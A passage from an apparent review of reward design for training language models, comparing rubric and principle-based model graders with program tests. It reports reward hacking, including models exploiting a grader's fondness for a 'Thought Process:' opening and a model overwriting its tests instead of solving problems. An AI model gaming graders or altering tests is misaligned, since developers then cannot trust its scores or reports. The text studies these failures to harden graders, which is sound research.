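The inference depends on its assumptions being right. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the agent needs a prior, an initial estimate of how likely each intention is, and can't infer an intention that the prior excludes. The inference also assumes that the reward worked in the trial setting, which fails if the designer never watched the agent there. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) gets more evidence by having designers write a separate reward for each of several settings and combining those rewards.

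Skalse and colleagues also suggest, based on their theorem, that learned rewards may work better as aids to learning than as specifications to optimise. For coding agents, this is another reason to keep the prose specification alongside the tests.

### Rubrics and principles as rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats a program check as a rubric with a single criterion. Using a rubric with several criteria, scored by a model, extends the same training method to medical advice, science and writing. However, model graders make errors, and training then rewards responses that exploit them.

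*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares the training grader's verdicts with those of three stronger models. A weak grader gave credit when an answer met a criterion only partly or only implied the required point. For example, under the rubric for the note to support staff, it might accept "contact us with any problems" as an instruction for correcting a phone number. Gupta and Joshi report that on medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that the weak grader had credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% during training.

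A stronger grader showed no such growth, but judges without the rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The rubric left out some of what makes an answer good, and even an accurate grader can't correct for that. A program check with missing tests has the same problem.

Prose principles can also serve as rewards. A model compares two answers against a written principle, such as "choose the more honest answer", and its choices train a preference model that scores new answers. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists this kind of AI feedback alongside human comparisons as a source of preference-based rewards. A principle covers situations that nobody wrote a criterion for, but it leaves more to the grader's judgement. Rad and colleagues warn that AI feedback can have systematic biases, which don't average out as random errors do.

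A model grader's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to how well it will hold up as the reward in training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a specially trained grader that did well on such a set. When it was used as the reward, its scores diverged from those of GPT-4o, the reference grader, after about 450 training steps, and training eventually collapsed.

Some newer methods make the grader harder to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives priority to criteria that a program can verify and shows the grader only the evidence needed to judge each of the others. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) varies the rubric during training so the model can't rely on a simple template.

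Program checks and model graders often fail in different ways. A weak set of tests usually accepts a different faulty program for each task, so one trick rarely works on every task, and a developer can add a test that catches the faulty program. A phrase that fools a model grader may work on every task. Li, Pandey and Chen's tiny model was most likely to learn the mistake in that situation. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of a model's outputs became "Thought Process:" because the grader tended to approve answers that began that way.

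Program checks lose this advantage if the model can change them, because overwriting the tests earns the reward on any task. In another study in the same review, a small model overwrote the tests in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. Preventing the agent from changing the tests is therefore even more important in training than in everyday use.
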